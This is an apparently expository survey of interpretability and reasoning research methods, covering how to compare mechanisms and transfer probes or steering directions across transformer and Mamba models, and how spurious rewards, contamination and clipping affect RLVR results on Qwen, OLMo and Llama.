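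NNsight wraps a model's existing PyTorch code, so it can in principle open a Mamba, hybrid or mixture-of-experts model without anyone rewriting it, but the researcher has to know what each module computes. Tools such as nnterp build on NNsight to give transformer modules common names. Support for particular models changes with each release, and a model that loads may still lack a usable name for its state or its router, so testing the exact version is safer than relying on a list of supported models.

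Several faults give no error message. TransformerLens's original loader by default merges normalisation weights into neighbouring matrices and centres other matrices, which leaves the model's predictions the same but changes its activations. A direction fitted to these activations may not work in the unaltered model. Fast implementations of Mamba run the whole state update in one GPU operation and never store the intermediate states, so a hook cannot read them. They may also bypass the convolution module and use its weights directly, in which case a hook on that module never runs and an ablation there changes nothing. In many mixture-of-experts implementations, each expert receives only the tokens routed to it, so the seventh row of its activations may not correspond to the seventh token in the input.

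Three quick tests find most of these errors. The researcher can compare the library's output probabilities with those of the original code on the same text. She can save an activation, write it back unchanged and confirm that the output stays the same. Then she can replace it with zeros and confirm that the output changes, which it won't if the hook is in the wrong place or never runs. To check that she saved the right component, she can use it to recompute the next quantity by hand. For Mamba's state, that means multiplying hₜ by Cₜ and comparing the result with the layer's own yₜ, before the skip connection and the gate change it.

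## Checking that a finding or a fitted tool carries over to another model

Once a researcher has confirmed that her code reads the right activations, she can compare what she finds in two models. Suppose one Pythia model has an attention head that attends almost entirely to the previous token, and she wants to know whether another Pythia has the same head. She first has to decide what would make two heads the same, since she can't rely on matching head numbers when the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

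### Five ways for mechanisms to match

Trott proposes five axes along which a mechanism in one model might correspond to a mechanism in another.

| Axis | What has to match | Example for previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Both models have heads that attend to the previous token |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens in both |
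| Positional | Where it sits in the network | The heads are about halfway through the layers in both |
| Relational | How it works with other components | In both, a later head relies on their output |
| Configurational | Its geometry in the weights or activations | The heads' weights occupy the same region of weight space in both |

Trott treats function as the minimum and the other axes as further ways for mechanisms to agree or differ. Agreement on one axis doesn't guarantee agreement on another, so a claim that two models share a mechanism should name the axes tested.

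Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads in Pythia transformers of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds per size. A head's score is the average share of attention that each token gives to the one before it. He scored every head on ten English stories at 16 points in each model's training and tracked the highest score in each model.

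Strong previous-token attention appeared at around step 1,000 in all four model sizes. One curve for all the models, with only the logarithm of the training step as input, accounted for 95% of the variation in their highest scores (R² = 0.95). The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others, and across sizes they tended only loosely towards the middle layers.

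Any score that starts low in every model and rises once to a plateau will fit a shared curve fairly well, so the R² is less impressive than it looks. The narrow window for the rise, between steps 512 and 2,000 of 143,000 on the fitted curve, is better evidence. But all 36 models learned from the same data with the same number of tokens per step, so the test can't show whether the timing depends on the number of steps, the number of tokens or something about the text. Larger models also reached higher peaks, but they have more heads, and a maximum over more heads tends to be higher.

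Trott chose this narrow sample as an easy case, reasoning that findings that don't generalise across seeds of one model are unlikely to generalise further. He measured only where the heads attend, not whether they affect the model's predictions, so even their functional agreement is only partly established.

### Matching features between a transformer and Mamba

Mamba has no attention heads, so a comparison with a transformer needs a unit that both models have. *Towards Universality* uses sparse autoencoder features. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, then ran both models on the same million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they searched every layer of Mamba for the feature whose activations correlated most strongly with it. Two features that are active on the same tokens, in the same proportions,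 have a correlation of 1.

Mamba's 24 layers provide 589,824 candidates, and the best match among that many will correlate to some degree with almost anything, so the average best match needs a baseline.

| Pythia's features matched against | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Random autoencoders | Under 0.20 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| A second Pythia with a different training seed | 0.725 |
| A second autoencoder on the same Pythia | 0.806 |

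The last two rows provide baselines for interpreting the Mamba figure. Retraining only the autoencoder lowers the average from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Retraining the model as well lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.044 more. By this measure, Pythia's features are nearly as similar to Mamba's as to another Pythia's.

The average depends heavily on how many simple features a model has, though. Features for a single token, such as a punctuation mark, match best. Abstract features match less well, partly because two features can share a theme but respond to different examples with different strengths. When the researchers searched from Mamba to Pythia instead, the average was 0.74, slightly higher than between two Pythias. Mamba is unlikely to resemble Pythia more than another Pythia does, and the researchers attribute the higher average to simple features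 filling more of Mamba's layers. The original search, from Pythia to Mamba, had twice as many layers to choose from as the search between two Pythias, which may have raised the 0.681 slightly.

Single-token features may also match simply because both models use the same tokenizer and their residual streams begin as embeddings of the current token. A comma feature, for example, might have a match even in an untrained network, so an untrained Mamba would be a stricter baseline than a random autoencoder.

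The gap between architectures was similar in models with 2.8 billion parameters (0.792 for Mamba and 0.847 for another Pythia). RWKV matched less well, at 0.61 when the search ran from Pythia to RWKV and 0.49 in the other direction. It is hard to tell how much of that drop comes from the architecture without a second RWKV seed for comparison.

Matching features tended to appear at similar relative depths. A feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its best match near layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Their positions agreed more closely than Trott found for previous-token heads.

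The method is much better at finding similarities than differences. A Pythia feature with no good match in Mamba may be specific to transformers, but it may also be abstract or an artefact of the autoencoder. The researchers couldn't identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture.

### The same algorithm in different parts

Two models could have matching features but combine them differently, so *Towards Universality* also compares a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a computation, across models. The circuit performs induction, which means continuing a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains "Lyon Metro" and later "Lyon", the circuit predicts "Metro".

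Transformers usually do this with two attention heads. A previous-token head in one layer copies information about "Lyon" into the vector for "Metro". At the second "Lyon", an induction head in a later layer attends to "Metro" because it came after the first "Lyon", and raises the probability that "Metro" comes next.

The researchers looked for the equivalent in Mamba by replacing parts of its computation with values from a slightly different text and measuring the effect on the prediction. The state in layer 17 mattered most. Information about the pair enters that state one token late because Mamba's short convolution mixes "Lyon" and "Metro" at the token after "Metro", and the state stores them there. At the second "Lyon", the model retrieves "Metro" from the state.

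The two circuits perform the same function, and their components relate in partly the same way, since both have a step that joins neighbouring tokens and a step that retrieves the result. But in Mamba the convolution does the job of the previous-token head, and both steps happen within layer 17, while the transformer needs two layers. A researcher counting previous-token heads would find none in Mamba, although Mamba performs their function.

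The one-token delay also makes the circuit easy to miss. A researcher who copied the experiment from a transformer and replaced what enters Mamba's state at "Metro" itself would see little effect and might conclude that Mamba has no induction circuit. The evidence for the circuit comes from one small Mamba model, and the researchers acknowledge that they compared the circuits only qualitatively.

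### Similar performance with different internals

Induction is one possible basis for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a model that has picked up the pattern answers "Lima". *Is attention required for ICL?* reports that all thirteen architectures it tested on synthetic tasks, including some that aren't transformers, could learn in context. It is harder to find out whether they do it in the same way.

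*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) compares seven models with about a billion parameters each: three transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2 and two hybrids. The tasks include some that require knowledge stored in the model, such as naming a country's capital, and others that depend on the text in the prompt, such as classifying the sentiment of a passage.

All seven models learned in context. On the second kind of task, Mamba-2 and the hybrid Zamba2 gained little from correct examples, perhaps because they had already learned the usual labels. So Wang and colleagues consistently swapped the labels, for example using "non-hate" wherever "hate" was correct, and counted the swapped answer as right. Every model then improved when given examples with the swapped labels.

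Wang and colleagues looked inside the models using function vectors, which earlier work had found in transformers. A function vector is the average output of one head at the last token of prompts that demonstrate a task. To find the important heads, they put these averages into prompts whose examples had shuffled answers and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. They then added the averages for the most important heads to prompts with no examples. If performance improves, the vectors must carry some of the information that the examples would have provided.

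Steering with the vectors clearly helped the transformers, Mamba and both hybrids on the stored-knowledge tasks, but it hardly changed Mamba-2's results. In the hybrids, most of the improvement came from the attention layers. In Hymba, which runs attention and Mamba side by side, steering the attention part alone helped less than steering both. The vectors were much less useful on the tasks that depend on the prompt's text, so even within one model they don't explain all in-context learning.

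Wang and colleagues suggest that Mamba-2 uses a different mechanism, but it might just divide its information differently. They treated the whole output of a Mamba layer as one head, while a Mamba-2 layer has many small heads. Steering the top 10% of heads therefore changes entire layers in Mamba but only small slices of layers in Mamba-2. They also suggest that a single Mamba-2 head may be too small to hold much information about a task.

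Wang and colleagues also steered whole layers, which makes for a fairer comparison. They describe strong effects in Mamba's middle layers and the hybrids' attention layers but mention none in Mamba-2, which suggests a real difference. However, they couldn't control what the models were trained on, and the internals of Qwen and Llama also differed somewhat, although both are transformers. Attributing the difference to architecture would require a matched comparison.

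### Carrying a fitted tool through a learned map

A researcher with a truth direction w for one model may want to use it in a second model without fitting a new direction. If the second model's activations were just a rotation R of the first's, she could estimate R by running the same prompts through both models, and then use Rw. For real models, she can look for the linear map that best predicts one model's activations from the other's.

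Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested this approach on 11 instruction-tuned models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Each model can be the source of a tool or its target, which makes 110 ordered pairs. For each pair, they fitted a map W by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ‖y − xW‖² + λ‖W‖².

Here x and y are the source and target models' activations at the last token of the same prompt, rescaled to length 1, and λ penalises large entries in W. A direction δ in the source becomes δW in the target. Fitting W requires only pairs of activations, without labels.

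The experimenters carried over three tools. The correctness direction is the activation for a right answer minus the average activation for wrong answers to the same question, averaged over 50 questions. To answer a new multiple-choice question, one picks the candidate whose activation lies furthest along this direction. The sentiment probe is the difference between the average activation for 50 positive film reviews and that for 50 negative ones. The refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests when added to its activations.

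For the correctness and refusal directions, Armstrong and colleagues report recovery, the share of the target's own effect that the carried tool reproduces:

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀).

For correctness, E₀ is the target model's ordinary accuracy, when it picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, and E_native is its accuracy with a direction fitted in that same model. On ARC, a set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B has an E₀ of 52% and an E_native of 78%. If a direction carried over from another model scored 65%, its recovery would be (65 − 52) / (78 − 52) = 50%.

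The results depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map. The "general" map uses 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. Other versions add unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool works on, such as reviews for the sentiment probe, or use only GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives average recovery, and average accuracy for the sentiment probe.

| Map | ARC correctness | TruthfulQA correctness | Sentiment accuracy | Refusal steering |
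|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 16% | 77% | 81.7% | 54% |
| General plus task prompts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% | 102% |
| General plus similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% | 88% |
| Maths problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% | 2% |
| Random direction through the general map | −149% | −3% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Random direction in the target | −150% | −6% | 52.2% | 1% |

Sentiment probes fitted in the target models average 89.5% accuracy, so the carried probe is as accurate when the map includes task prompts.

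The large negative numbers for ARC follow from the choice of E₀. Guessing among four answers gives about 25% accuracy, well below Qwen2.5-7B's ordinary 52%, so the recovery is (25 − 52) / 26, or about −104%. The same calculation for all nine ARC targets gives an average of about −159%, close to the results for the random directions, so those directions perform at roughly chance level.

The same choice makes the general map look worse than it is. In Qwen2.5-7B, 16% recovery would mean an accuracy of about 56%, which is only slightly better than the model's ordinary accuracy but far above chance. If E₀ were chance, recovery would be about 59% with the general map and 94% with task prompts. Recovery is also hard to interpret without the underlying accuracies because it depends on how much the target's own direction gains. That gain averages about 22 points on ARC and 38 on TruthfulQA, so losing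 10 points of accuracy lowers recovery by about 45 percentage points on ARC but only 26 on TruthfulQA.

Armstrong and colleagues averaged recovery only over targets whose own tool works, because a small difference between E_native and E₀ makes the ratio unstable. This excludes two models on ARC and one for refusal steering. The exclusion is reasonable, but the averages therefore measure how well a tool carries over to models where the finding recurs, not how often it recurs.

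The uncertainty intervals come from resampling whole models instead of pairs, which makes them two to three times wider. For refusal steering with the general map, the interval is 37% to 70%, whereas resampling pairs would give 47% to 59%. On ARC, the interval is −23% to 46% with the general map and 66% to 101% with task prompts.

### Why unlabelled prompts made such a difference

The general map's training prompts already included 600 ARC questions, but without answers. The correctness direction compares a right answer with wrong answers to the same question, and the training data for a map fitted only on questions doesn't show what changes in the two models when only the answer changes. Armstrong and colleagues supplied this variation by adding the candidate answers to 200 ARC and 200 TruthfulQA questions, without marking which were right.

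The coverage score measures how much of a tool lies in directions where the map has data. Let s be the variation in the source model's activations along a direction, across the prompts used to fit the map. Ridge regression with penalty λ keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the tool's component along that direction. The coverage score c is the length of the part that is kept divided by the tool's original length.

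Suppose the source's activations have two directions, one that changes with the question and one that changes with the answer. The correctness direction is (0.6, 0.8), and λ is 1. In the general prompts, s is 99 for questions and 1 for answers, so the map keeps 99% of the first component and half of the second. That leaves (0.594, 0.4), which has a coverage of 0.72 and is turned 19° towards the question direction. If candidate answers raise s for answers to 19, the map leaves (0.594, 0.76), which has a coverage of 0.96 and is turned by only 1°.

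In the experiment, the candidate answers raised average coverage for ARC from 0.58 to 0.83. Recovery grew with the number of questions whose candidates the map included:

| Questions added from each dataset | ARC recovery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 25 | 65% |
| 50 | 77% |
| 100 | 83% |
| 200 | 88% |

Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the two models' activations are linearly related on the relevant prompts, the expected error in the transferred tool comes only from the part the data don't cover. The assumption seems reasonable for these models, since a nonlinear map predicted the target model's activations only slightly better than a linear one.

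Coverage also explains an earlier finding from the same group that maps fail outside the domain they were fitted on. In the new experiments, a map fitted on one domain had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A negative R² means the map predicts worse than using the average activation for that domain. Even a map fitted on eight domains had an R² of −0.62 on the ninth. A map fitted on all nine had an average R² of 0.47, about as good as nine separate maps.

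Across more than 16,000 runs, the coverage score correlates with performance at between 0.45 and 0.71, depending on the tool. But the runs differ mainly in which prompts went into the map. When Armstrong and colleagues held the general map's prompts fixed, coverage did not predict which pairs would do well on refusal steering (a correlation of −0.05). Similar scores can also go with very different performance on different tools. Average coverage of 0.83 goes with 88% recovery on ARC, while 0.88 goes with 54% for refusal steering. A researcher can therefore use coverage to choose prompts for a map, but no single value guarantees that a tool will work.

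### What the random controls rule out

A direction carried over from another model may change the target model's behaviour simply because any disturbance of that size would. To test this, Armstrong and colleagues tried random directions of the same length in the target. They also passed random source directions through the general map, in case the map turns any input into something that affects behaviour. Neither control produced more than 1% recovery for refusal steering, so the effect is specific to the real direction.

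Armstrong and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier attempts to carry steering directions across models. In 2025, Oozeer and colleagues succeeded in models with up to 3 billion parameters, using maps fitted on each task's own data. In 2026, Syed mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The mapped direction changed the models' behaviour, but random and orthogonal directions changed it about as much. Also in 2026, Agarwal reported success for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and worse results in smaller models.

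The success of Oozeer and colleagues is consistent with the coverage explanation, since their maps had data where the tools operate. In Syed's result, poor coverage could explain why a carried direction did no better than a random one, but not why random directions had any effect. The measure of misalignment may have responded to any disturbance, in which case no map could have passed the test. A researcher can check for this before fitting a map by adding random directions to the target model and seeing whether the measure changes.

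Agarwal's size limit conflicts more directly with the newer results. The two smallest models that Armstrong and colleagues tested, with 1.0 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102% of refusal steering when the map included task prompts. On ARC, however, the two smallest models recovered between −25% and 89% when used as sources, depending on the target, while every larger source recovered at least 86%.

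The best results lack a control. They used maps trained with task prompts, but the random source directions went only through the general map. For the refusal direction, the task prompts are 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, so the difference between the two groups is a large part of what the map learns. That map might turn even a random source direction partly toward the target model's own refusal direction. The effect may be small, since the training set also includes 5,400 general questions, but sending random directions through the same map would measure it. The correctness direction needs the same check.

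### Is carrying a tool better than refitting it?

Armstrong and colleagues compared tools carried over from another model with tools built in the target model. The carried correctness direction recovered 88% on ARC when the map included 200 unlabelled questions from each dataset, about the same as a direction fitted in the target on 25 labelled questions (86%). When only ten unlabelled reviews were added to the map, the carried sentiment probe was 3.6 points less accurate than the target's standard probe, compared with 12.7 points for a probe fitted on ten labelled reviews.

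They conclude that carrying a tool over can replace labels in the target. But the right answer to an ARC question is the same for every model, so whoever fitted the direction in the source could run the same 50 labelled questions through the target and fit a new one. Armstrong and colleagues accept a similar point for refusal steering, noting that the same prompts are enough to build the direction in the target.

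Transferring a fitted tool to another model is more useful when someone has published a direction without its training data, or when the tool takes a lot of compute to train. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used linear maps with an added constant to move sparse autoencoders between models of different sizes. Starting from a smaller model's autoencoder could halve the compute needed to train one for a larger model. Armstrong and colleagues tested only single directions, and note that sparse autoencoder features and circuits may need other kinds of map.

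Their procedure also relies on some knowledge of the target model. They steered refusal halfway through the layers in ten of the eleven models. In Qwen2.5-72B, the model's own direction had no effect there at any strength, so they steered at three-quarters depth, where it did. They also chose the steering strength by testing the target's own direction. Someone who had only the direction carried over from another model would have to find a working depth and strength by trial and error.

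### What the title's claim covers

The 11 models are all dense attention transformers from five vendors, including several sizes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Armstrong and colleagues also tested four base models with the correctness and sentiment tools, but these are earlier versions of models already in the sample. The evidence supports the claim that some linear tools carry over between open dense transformers when the map has suitable data. It doesn't cover state-space models, hybrids or mixtures of experts, so "not model-specific" is a fair description only for dense transformers.

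Within that class, recovery depended little on whether the models came from the same vendor once the map included task prompts. Recovery for refusal steering averaged 102% both within and across vendors, and ARC recovery was 85% within vendors and 88% across them. The general map transferred the ARC direction better within vendors (45%) than across them (11%), but the intervals were wide. Five vendors is a small sample, and the models may share training data.

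The transfer of the refusal direction shows that the two models arrive at similar representations and that these affect the output in similar ways. It doesn't show that the models computed them by similar steps. The map links activations at the last token, after each model has gathered information from the rest of the text, so it would work equally well if one model had used attention and the other a convolution and a running state, as in the induction circuits. Armstrong and colleagues describe the transfer as evidence that the mechanism corresponds across models, which on Trott's axes is more than the test can establish. The evidence is weaker for the correctness and sentiment tools, because Armstrong and colleagues used these only to read activations, not to steer. A direction that partly tracked plausibility would carry over just as well.

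The matched features in *Towards Universality* give some reason to expect that a linear map would also work between a transformer and Mamba. The procedure doesn't require attention layers, and Mamba has the residual stream and last token that it uses. Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B would make a good first pair because they share training data and a tokenizer. Both are base models that don't reliably refuse requests, so the sentiment probe would be the natural tool to transfer. A researcher would first confirm that a probe trained on each model works there, then fit the map with and without unlabelled reviews, and pass random directions through both maps. Transferring the probe to a second Pythia-2.8B trained from a different seed would show how much accuracy it loses when the architecture stays the same.

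## Testing reasoning methods across model families

Most reasoning methods need only the text a model writes, whereas probes and steering directions require access to its activations. Researchers can therefore try reasoning methods on almost any model and compare model families with little effort, but these comparisons can easily be unfair.

Researchers make different claims about different kinds of reasoning method. A training method changes a model's weights, for example by rewarding correct answers to maths problems. An answering procedure changes only how the model is used, for example by sampling several answers and choosing one. Researchers who propose either kind claim that it will improve other models too. A trace measure scores some property of the chain of thought without trying to improve the model, and researchers who propose one claim that the score means the same thing in every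 model.

### What to hold equal

| Setting | Training method | Answering procedure | Trace measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | Each model's usual template, the same before and after training | Same instructions and same rule for reading off the answer | Same questions and same wording of any hints |
| Token budget | Same output limit, training steps and number of sampled answers | Same total tokens per question for every procedure | Room for every model to finish, and a judge that reads the whole trace |
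| Tuning effort | Same number of settings tried on each model | Same search on each model, on questions kept out of the test | Keywords and judge prompts checked on every model's traces |
| Baseline accuracy | The untrained model's score with a good ordinary prompt | The same model's score from one plain call | Each model's accuracy, and how often a hint changes its answer |
| Exposure to test questions | Some questions newer than every model's training data | The same | The same, since a memorised answer may be harder to sway |

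Researchers should often choose a setting for each model by the same rule rather than give every model the same setting. For example, two models may need different prompt templates, and giving both the same one could handicap whichever was trained on another. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 19.4 percentage points over its default prompt. If a researcher starts from the default prompt, a training method that only moves the model away from a bad format could appear to teach it a great deal. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one prompted with worked examples or asked to reason step by step, because such prompting requires no training.

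Scoring code can also favour one family. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes an extra step in Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code. If the correct answer is a letter from A to E and the code has extracted something else, this step searches the model's text for a letter. A model scored without that step could lose marks for its formatting alone.

Token budgets need similar care. The three-model distillation study gave one model an eighth of the others' limit. Baseline accuracy usually can't be made equal, but it changes what a gain means. An eight-point gain removes 80% of the errors of a model that starts at 90% accuracy, but only 13% for one that starts at 40%.

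### Random rewards that help one family

The best-known failure to generalise comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each question, the program scores each one 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) replaced these scores with increasingly bad ones. It started with Qwen2.5-Math models, which many RLVR researchers use as their main or only test case, and then repeated the training on eight other models.

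The table gives changes in MATH-500 accuracy, in percentage points. For OLMo and Llama it gives only the direction of the result.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | OLMo2-7B | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 49.4% | 9.0% | 36.8% |
| Reward for the correct answer | +29.1 | Clear gain | Gain |
| Reward for a chosen wrong answer | +24.1 | Little change or a loss | Little change or a loss |
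| Reward by coin toss | +21.4 | Little change or a loss | Little change or a loss |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gained 13.8 points when it was rewarded for any answer inside a box, right or wrong. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with most of the bad rewards too, though smaller models benefited less from random rewards.

Suppose a new reward raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 22 points. A random reward raises it by 21.4, so the gain is little evidence that the new reward is useful. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods that use little or no labelled data, and both worked well on Qwen models but often failed to help other families. Every experiment on a new reward should include a random-reward run on each model, which serves the same purpose as the random steering directions used earlier.

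### Memorised questions or a useful habit

One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests this by showing models the first part of a problem and asking them to continue it. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct 54.60% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* makes a good case that MATH-500 is a poor test for Qwen2.5-Math.

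Shao and colleagues found that random and wrong-answer rewards improved accuracy less on newer questions. On AIME 2024, a maths competition, each raised accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, compared with 15.3 for correct-answer rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than those for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

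Prior exposure to the test questions doesn't establish that random rewards work by recovering memorised answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when researchers changed the numbers in familiar questions, which recall of the original answers can't explain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers that switch the model into memorisation, but treats any question the model goes from getting wrong to getting right during training as leaked. The model could also improve on a question for other reasons, such as learning a better method, so this labelling assumes part of what the experiment is meant to test.

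Shao and colleagues propose a different cause, a habit they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program and then predicts its output, although it cannot run code. After the model was trained with random rewards, the share of its answers containing code rose from 65% to as much as 95.6%. Whether this habit helps depends on the model.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | Change when told to use Python |
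|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | – | −21.6 |

(The paper gives both 28.0% and 35.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B without code. Only 28.0% fits the model's overall accuracy.)

The last column comes from making each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This is better evidence than the correlation between code and accuracy, because the researchers changed the behaviour themselves. They also discouraged code by withholding rewards from answers that contained Python. Rewarding boxed answers then no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding wrong answers still helped it as much as before on MATH-500, so code can't be the whole explanation.

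The same restriction helped a model from another family. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse when rewarded for boxed or wrong answers, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively once the reward also required an answer without code. A reward that does not favour correct answers can therefore help if it happens to favour what the particular model does well.

### Alignment, clipping and entropy

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) proposes the broader hypothesis that such rewards work when the model is already good at the task. It measures this existing ability with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in 20% of independent attempts, its pass@8 on that problem is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so it will usually find a correct solution within eight attempts despite its low accuracy.

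This hypothesis predicts that the success of random rewards depends on the pairing of model and task, so Llama should benefit from them on tasks it already does well. That is more useful than dividing models into Qwen and everything else, because researchers can measure pass@k before training. But a model also has a high pass@k on questions it has memorised, so the hypothesis can predict where random rewards will work without showing whether the model is reasoning or remembering.

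None of this explains how rewards assigned by coin toss can push a model in any direction. GRPO, the algorithm in these experiments, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If four of eight answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, those four have an advantage A of +1 and the other four have −1. A coin toss makes every answer, right or wrong, equally likely to get either value, so the average advantage is zero. This holds even if most of the rewarded answers are correct, because most of the penalised ones will be too.

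Shao and colleagues trace the push to clipping, a limit on how far one batch of answers can change the model. Let r be a token's probability in the updated model divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. Leaving aside a separate penalty for drifting from the original model, GRPO maximises

min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A ).

Let r be the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Clipping stops pushing a rewarded token up once r passes 1 + ε, and stops pushing a penalised token down once r falls below 1 − ε. If ε is 0.2, a token that starts with a probability of 0.9 has limits of 1.08 and 0.72. No probability can reach 1.08, so clipping can stop the downward pushes on this token but never the upward ones. For a token that starts at 0.02, the limits are 0.024 and 0.016, and both can apply. Over many randomly assigned rewards, the model therefore does more of what it already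 did often, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes writing code.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, the steady gain and the increase in code did not appear within 650 steps. However, unclipped runs with other random seeds sometimes improved and sometimes got worse by chance, so it is hard to attribute the difference to clipping without many runs of each kind.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the explanation. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Lower entropy makes a model's answers more consistent, but they can still be wrong. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers*, the paper also argues that the clipping bias is too small to carry a learning signal and that stronger models outside the Qwen family can also gain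 from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues against contamination too, since its training data doesn't appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. That argument addresses the training questions, whereas the reconstruction results concern test questions.

These explanations can all be partly true. A strong habit can be useful, a memorised solution can be one such habit, and clipping can reinforce either. The experiments are hard to combine or compare fairly because they use different prompts, clipping settings and models.

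### Two checkpoints with identical rewards

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B that share the same architecture, size and lineage. One was saved at the end of main pretraining, and the other 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a later stage with more curated and task-focused text.

Each of the two checkpoints wrote a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, and the researchers assigned random rewards to the answers. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, giving each checkpoint the same answers and rewards within a set. They ran every combination of checkpoint and answer set 16 times.

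| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set. *Exploration vs Exploitation* attributes the advantage of stronger models to their making fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer to be rewarded by chance. That can't explain the difference here, because both checkpoints trained on the same mistakes. Leaked test questions are also an unlikely cause, because the researchers generated the problems themselves.

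The gains varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. In the second row, the best run rose by 66.5 points. The 16 runs together gained about 72 points, so the other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. The evidence from the earlier checkpoint's answers therefore rests largely on one run. The evidence from the later checkpoint's answers is stronger, because no single run could produce an average gain of 13.7 points.

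Mao and colleagues also count the result as evidence against the clipping explanation, but it is less decisive on that point. Clipping favours tokens to which the learner already assigns high probability, and the two checkpoints may assign very different probabilities to the same answer. Repeating the experiment with clipping turned off would test the explanation.

Another of their experiments suggests what a model might learn from random rewards. They replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. This training raised a later mid-training checkpoint's accuracy on real arithmetic questions from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions, so training probably made it better at using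 what it knew, or at setting out its answers. The researchers acknowledge that the model may only have learned a better way of generating text.

Results can vary widely between checkpoints of the same model, which matters when comparing model families. The OLMo checkpoint from the end of pretraining gained 79.5 points on average with correct rewards and 4.3 with random rewards, while the checkpoint 5 billion tokens later gained 26.8 with random rewards. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. "Random rewards don't work on OLMo" is therefore a claim about particular checkpoints and tasks. Matching baseline accuracy wouldn't remove the problem, because two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

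### Repeating an answering procedure on a second model

Answering procedures take less compute to test on new models because they need no training. Moghe and Chin (2026) compared four of them in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*. Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

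In the simplest procedure, the model gives its answer in a single call. In the second, it writes out its reasoning first. In the third, the pipeline, several copies of the model study the examples and write notes, and other copies turn the notes into Python programs. The harness, the software that runs these calls, checks each program against the examples. In the fourth, the orchestrator, a copy whose program fails can also request a fresh look at the examples.

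Moghe and Chin developed the procedures on DeepSeek V3.2 and then repeated the comparison on Qwen3-235B. Rate limits and cost restricted the repeat to 99 tasks and three program-writing copies instead of five, so they compared the Qwen results with DeepSeek results for the same tasks and number of copies. They kept the harness, scoring and cost accounting the same.

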